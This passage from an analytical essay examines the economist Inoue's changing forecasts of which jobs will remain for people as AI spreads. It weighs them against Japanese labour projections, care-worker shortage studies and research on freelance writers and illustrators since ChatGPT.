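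Slower hiring mainly hurts people who are starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. This is consistent with Inoue's view that experience and judgement will be worth keeping, but it is weak evidence about management because most experienced workers aren't managers.

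Forecasts for Japanese managers are less favourable. In the 2025 version of its employment forecast, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry expected Japan to need 1.24 million managers in 2040, down from 1.43 million in 2021. If current trends continued, 1.75 million people would be available for those jobs. The surplus would be 29%, compared with about 16% for clerical workers, although the ministry's 2026 revision roughly doubled the clerical surplus. The forecast means that management could employ fewer people even if the work stays human, not that AI can manage a company.

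Past rankings of automation risk are a poor guide to which occupations will shrink. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) measured how American work changed between 2005 and 2015. Most of the change took place within occupations, and an occupation's initial level of automation was only weakly related to whether its employment later grew or fell.

### A shortage of carers

The Recruit Works Institute's *未来予測2040* (2023) predicts that by 2040 Japan will lack 25.3% of the care workers it needs. It also predicts a 24.2% shortage of drivers, whose work Inoue expects machines to take over almost entirely, so the shortage of carers doesn't confirm that hospitality work will stay human. A shortage means that employers want more workers than they can get at the wages they offer, whether or not a machine could do the job. It also gives employers a strong reason to try machines, and the institute recommends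 thorough automation as a remedy.

The ministry's 2025 forecast shows no such shortage in service occupations as a whole, with 7.14 million jobs and 7.24 million people to fill them, partly because it assumes heavy investment in labour-saving equipment. In the same forecast, health and welfare employ about 4.5 million professionals and 2.55 million service workers in 2040. Together they make up more than a tenth of all Japanese workers, even without counting managers, novelists or hotel staff. Inoue's forecast for the following decade can therefore hold only if care jobs disappear very quickly or "a tenth" is read loosely.

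Robots have not had that effect in Japanese nursing homes so far. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, used differences in local subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff, though regular nurses' monthly pay fell. The robots did tasks such as monitoring residents at night or helping to lift them. A home that can't fill its vacancies has little reason to dismiss anyone when it gets such a robot, but it might if a robot could work a whole shift alone.

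## Did Inoue change the view when AI began to do creative work?

Inoue still lists creativity, management and hospitality as the jobs AI will leave to people, but has described creative work differently since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Inoue now thinks AI will hit creators first, and that the creative work left to people will mostly consist of telling AI what to make.

### Creators before and after ChatGPT

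In the 2016 book, Inoue did not place creative workers among the first to lose their jobs. According to Chen's review, Inoue thought that office paperwork was the easiest work to replace and that specialised AI could not yet replace manual work or brain work such as product planning. By April 2021 Inoue thought AI was starting to take some well-paid jobs, but these were in finance, where computers had an advantage because they are good with numbers.

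Inoue already doubted that creative work could support many people, for reasons that had little to do with what AI could create. YouTube and TikTok had created new occupations, but a few people earned a lot and most of the rest earned pocket money. Inoue said that an unemployed person would probably be angry if you told them to become a YouTuber. He says the largest group of creative workers earns 100,000 yen a year or less, but he gives no source, and the figure depends on whether creative workers include people who, for example, upload one song a year and may not want to make a living from music.

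In November 2023 Inoue published *AI失業* ("AI Unemployment"), subtitled "How Will Generative AI Take Our Jobs?" In the preface, Inoue argues that generative AI lets anyone enter occupations that used to need specialists, so the specialists lose work. Inoue predicts that the number of professional creators will fall first, then the number of office workers generally.

Takashi Uchiyama makes a similar argument in *道具としての AI とクリエイティブ産業の拡大* (2023), an essay on AI as a creative tool. Uchiyama divides creative workers into professionals who always have work, semi-professionals who sometimes do, and amateurs. AI helps some amateurs produce work good enough to take paid jobs from other people, and it relieves professionals of tedious tasks. Uchiyama thought the best people in animation and games were still well ahead of AI.

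Inoue was less reassuring in an interview for the magazine *Works* in early 2024. He had asked a generative AI to write about the history of AI, and was shocked to find the result much better than his own writing. He then gave a different list of the work that would remain once general-purpose AI arrived: creative work, ghost work and hands-on work. Creative workers would need to be good at directing AI, he said, and only a few people had the right sense for it. Most people would end up in ghost work or hands-on jobs.

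This list leaves out management. It includes care workers because AI alone can't do physical work, whether or not patients prefer a person. The simplest explanation is that Inoue was describing the years between general-purpose AI and general-purpose robots, whereas CMH covers the jobs left after both have arrived.

### An explosion of direction work

Inoue is much more optimistic in the 2025 article. He predicts an "explosive" (translated) increase in direction work, which means deciding what to make, instructing AI to make it and judging the result. This work would include developing products and business models as well as art, and many of the remaining office workers would do it. An accountant who knew only accounting would probably lose their job to an AI agent.

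Inoue's reason is that people with ideas will no longer need technical skills or much money. An app that took an experienced engineer three months might take someone who can't program less than three days. Entertainment has early examples too, such as *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an 87-minute animated film that Inoue describes as made entirely with AI. Digital products already cost almost nothing to copy, and AI now removes most of the cost of making the first copy.

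Inoue's main example is a big animated film that once took a director and 50 illustrators a year. The director will be able to make it alone, using AI, in a little over a month. The old method takes

51 people × 12 months = 612 person-months

If "a little over a month" means 1.1 months, the industry would have to make about 556 films for every one it makes now to provide as much work. At 1.5 months, it would need 408. The number of apps would have to grow less, but still about thirtyfold.

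People don't have time to watch that many films. Someone who now watches ten 90-minute animated films a year would need more than 20 hours a day to watch 500 times as many, or 5,000. The novelist Keiichiro Hirano made the general point in the same issue of *Works* that AI will produce more and more content for an audience with a fixed number of hours.

The extra films could have smaller audiences instead. If total spending on animation stayed the same, computing were free, and viewers spread evenly over 500 times as many films, there would be enough money to pay about as many people as before. But viewers don't spread evenly, as Inoue pointed out about YouTube in 2021. A few directors would become rich and most would earn very little, so direction work could grow explosively while the number of people making a living from it fell.

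Directors may also struggle to get copyright for what they make. Uchiyama describes how Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. Allen had entered 624 prompts and edited the result in Photoshop, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it lacked the necessary human authorship. In another case, the office protected a comic's text and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Someone who writes a film's story would still own the story, but they may not be able to stop others from copying AI-generated images that they only selected.

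### Ghost work and manual jobs

Inoue expects most of the other remaining office work to be ghost work, such as labelling violent images. Many ghost workers find these tasks one at a time through online marketplaces, so their income is unstable.

In the 2025 article, Inoue attributes both direction work and ghost work to AI's lack of access to latent sensibility. This is a reasonable explanation for some direction work, but not for much ghost work. Most people agree on whether a picture shows a stabbing, and once they have labelled enough pictures, AI can label the rest. Ghost work could therefore shrink as AI improves, unless new systems keep creating new things to label.

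Inoue also expects many people to move from office jobs to manual ones, and welcomes this. Some of Inoue's students enjoy working in restaurants much more than studying or sitting at a desk, but choose office careers because of their parents, appearances or the pay. Inoue argues that restaurants should pay more, and that someone who starts as a waiter could eventually run a sushi restaurant for tourists and earn a good living.

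This advice is sensible for the next few years, but it's less clear how long it will remain so if general-purpose robots arrive when Inoue expects. Small restaurants may take much longer than large companies to buy them, but could still do so within a 40-year career. The restaurant owner is also a favourable example, because running a restaurant involves both management and hospitality, while a construction worker's job involves neither.

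### The list returns in 2026

On 15 April 2026 Inoue spoke online to an expert panel of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the *Study Group on the Relationship Between People and Digital Technologies* (2026). Near the end, the slides repeat the 2016 CMH list almost word for word, omitting only one of the original examples, the management of shops.

| Date | Work that Inoue expected to remain |
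|---|---|
| 2016 | Creativity, management and hospitality |
| Early 2024 | Creative work, ghost work and hands-on work |
| 2025 | Direction work and ghost work in offices, with many people moving to manual jobs |
| April 2026 | Creativity, management and hospitality |

Inoue does not appear to have retracted the list since then. But in the same slides, creators are the first group to face a crisis, from 2023, followed by office workers in general and later by scientists and manual workers.

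Inoue reconciles the list with the crisis by dividing content into two kinds. He predicts that AI will make "light" content more or less alone, while people will make "quality" content with AI's help, and that small teams will make films. The slides don't define either kind, so the prediction is hard to test. In the 2024 issue of *Works*, the programmer Ryo Shimizu described having ChatGPT draft a book of 80,000 Japanese characters and then rewriting almost all of it. That book counts as quality content because a person made it with AI's help. If a later model could write it alone, Inoue could call it light content, so the prediction would never fail.

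The meaning of creativity has narrowed too. In the animation example, the 50 people who draw the film lose their work, while the person who chooses and judges keeps theirs. That person's job is close to management, and Inoue uses the same word, "direction", for what is left of recruitment when AI agents do most of the steps. The creative and management jobs that the list separates could increasingly be the same jobs.

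Inoue also returned to the doubts of 2021 and 2024. On one slide, Inoue says it would be fine if every worker could become a director, but asks whether more than a handful could make a living from it. According to the minutes, Inoue told the panel that earnings would vary greatly even among directors, and that a few "super workers" (translated) would make most of the money. These remarks make the 2025 article's talk of an age in which anyone can be a director sound much less like a forecast about jobs. They don't contradict the article, which predicts a lot of direction work without saying how many people will earn a living from it.

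Oyama, a panel member, argued that people who have never made anything themselves can't really direct, and may think they are in charge while the AI leads them. Inoue replied that skills and knowledge would lose their value in the labour market, but that people would still need them to direct well. He said schools should teach direction and people should get hands-on experience.

The reply is hard to accept as it stands. If skilled illustrators make better directors, studios have a reason to pay for their skill, so it can't be worthless. Inoue's claim that skill *alone* will lose its value is more plausible, but it doesn't settle who will pay for the training. Illustrators used to learn by drawing for a wage under someone more experienced. If studios stop hiring the 50 illustrators, they may find it hard to replace the director in 20 years.

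### What happened to freelance writers and illustrators

Freelance websites give some of the earliest evidence on creative work, because clients there can stop hiring at short notice. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers whose work AI could do with those whose work it affected less, before and after the new tools came out. After ChatGPT's release, writers and others whose work it could do got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. After the release of image generators, designers and illustrators got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less.

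In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance website from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for jobs prone to automation had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that relied more on manual skills. Writing posts fell the most, by about 30%. Image generators reduced posts for image-making jobs by about 17%.

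These results conflict less than they appear to. Hui and colleagues followed people already working on the site, who can keep their regular clients even when fewer new advertisements appear. Both studies cover only the first months of generative AI, when the models were much weaker than they are now, so they are poor guides to how large the effect will eventually be.

Later research suggests that AI's effect on demand for workers depends on the type of job. Ole Teutloff and colleagues (*Winners and losers of generative AI*, 2025) found that demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% compared with the previous trend. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build chatbots almost tripled, though clients wanted fewer beginners in general.

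The fall in short jobs fits Inoue's prediction about light content, if short jobs are mostly simple ones. But Hui and colleagues found that a record of high-quality work didn't protect freelancers, and that some of the best were affected especially badly. This supports Inoue's claim that skill is losing its market value, but makes it less likely that the people who now make quality content will keep their work.

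*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, also offers some evidence on whether cheaper content brings enough new demand. They studied an online marketplace for pictures after it admitted AI-generated ones. The number of pictures on offer rose sharply and sales increased, but the number of artists working without AI fell. Sales grew far less than the several hundredfold increase that Inoue's animation example would require.

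Inoue says that in China, the job of drawing illustrations for video games has already become one of correcting AI's illustrations, for much lower pay. He gives no source, but Viola Zhou's *AI is already taking video game illustrators' jobs in China* (2023), a report for the news site Rest of World, describes the same change. A freelance artist who used to paint game posters told Zhou that companies now mainly offered work correcting AI images, at about a tenth of the old rate. A recruiter said illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year, but blamed regulation and the weak economy as well as AI.

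The change is real, but a few interviews can't show that it has happened across the whole Chinese games industry. The case also shows how easily creative work can become ghost work. An illustrator who adjusts the lighting on an AI's picture still uses artistic skill, but somebody else has decided what the picture should be.

### Can research stay on the list?

The 2026 slides list research and development under creativity, but they also forecast a crisis for scientists once "AI scientists" arrive. The two can be consistent if scientists end up like animators, with a few people choosing the questions and AI doing the rest. Inoue told the ministry's panel that people would still ask the first question.

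In 2025 Inoue wrote that AI could not yet do economics research as well as academics. But the 2026 slides summarise *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which AI almost fully automates programming in 2027 and starts to speed up AI research. Sciences that depend on laboratory work might change more slowly than AI research, much of which consists of writing and running programs. Still, if the scenario is even roughly right, it is hard to assume that research will remain a safe occupation until 2050.

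Inoue's argument about latent sensibility applies to only part of a researcher's work. It explains why an AI might not know that people want a back-scratcher, but not why it would overlook the most important number in a set of results, since noticing that number doesn't require a human body. Human desires matter more in deciding which questions are worth asking, so the case for keeping product planning on the list is stronger than the case for most of the research done after a question is chosen.
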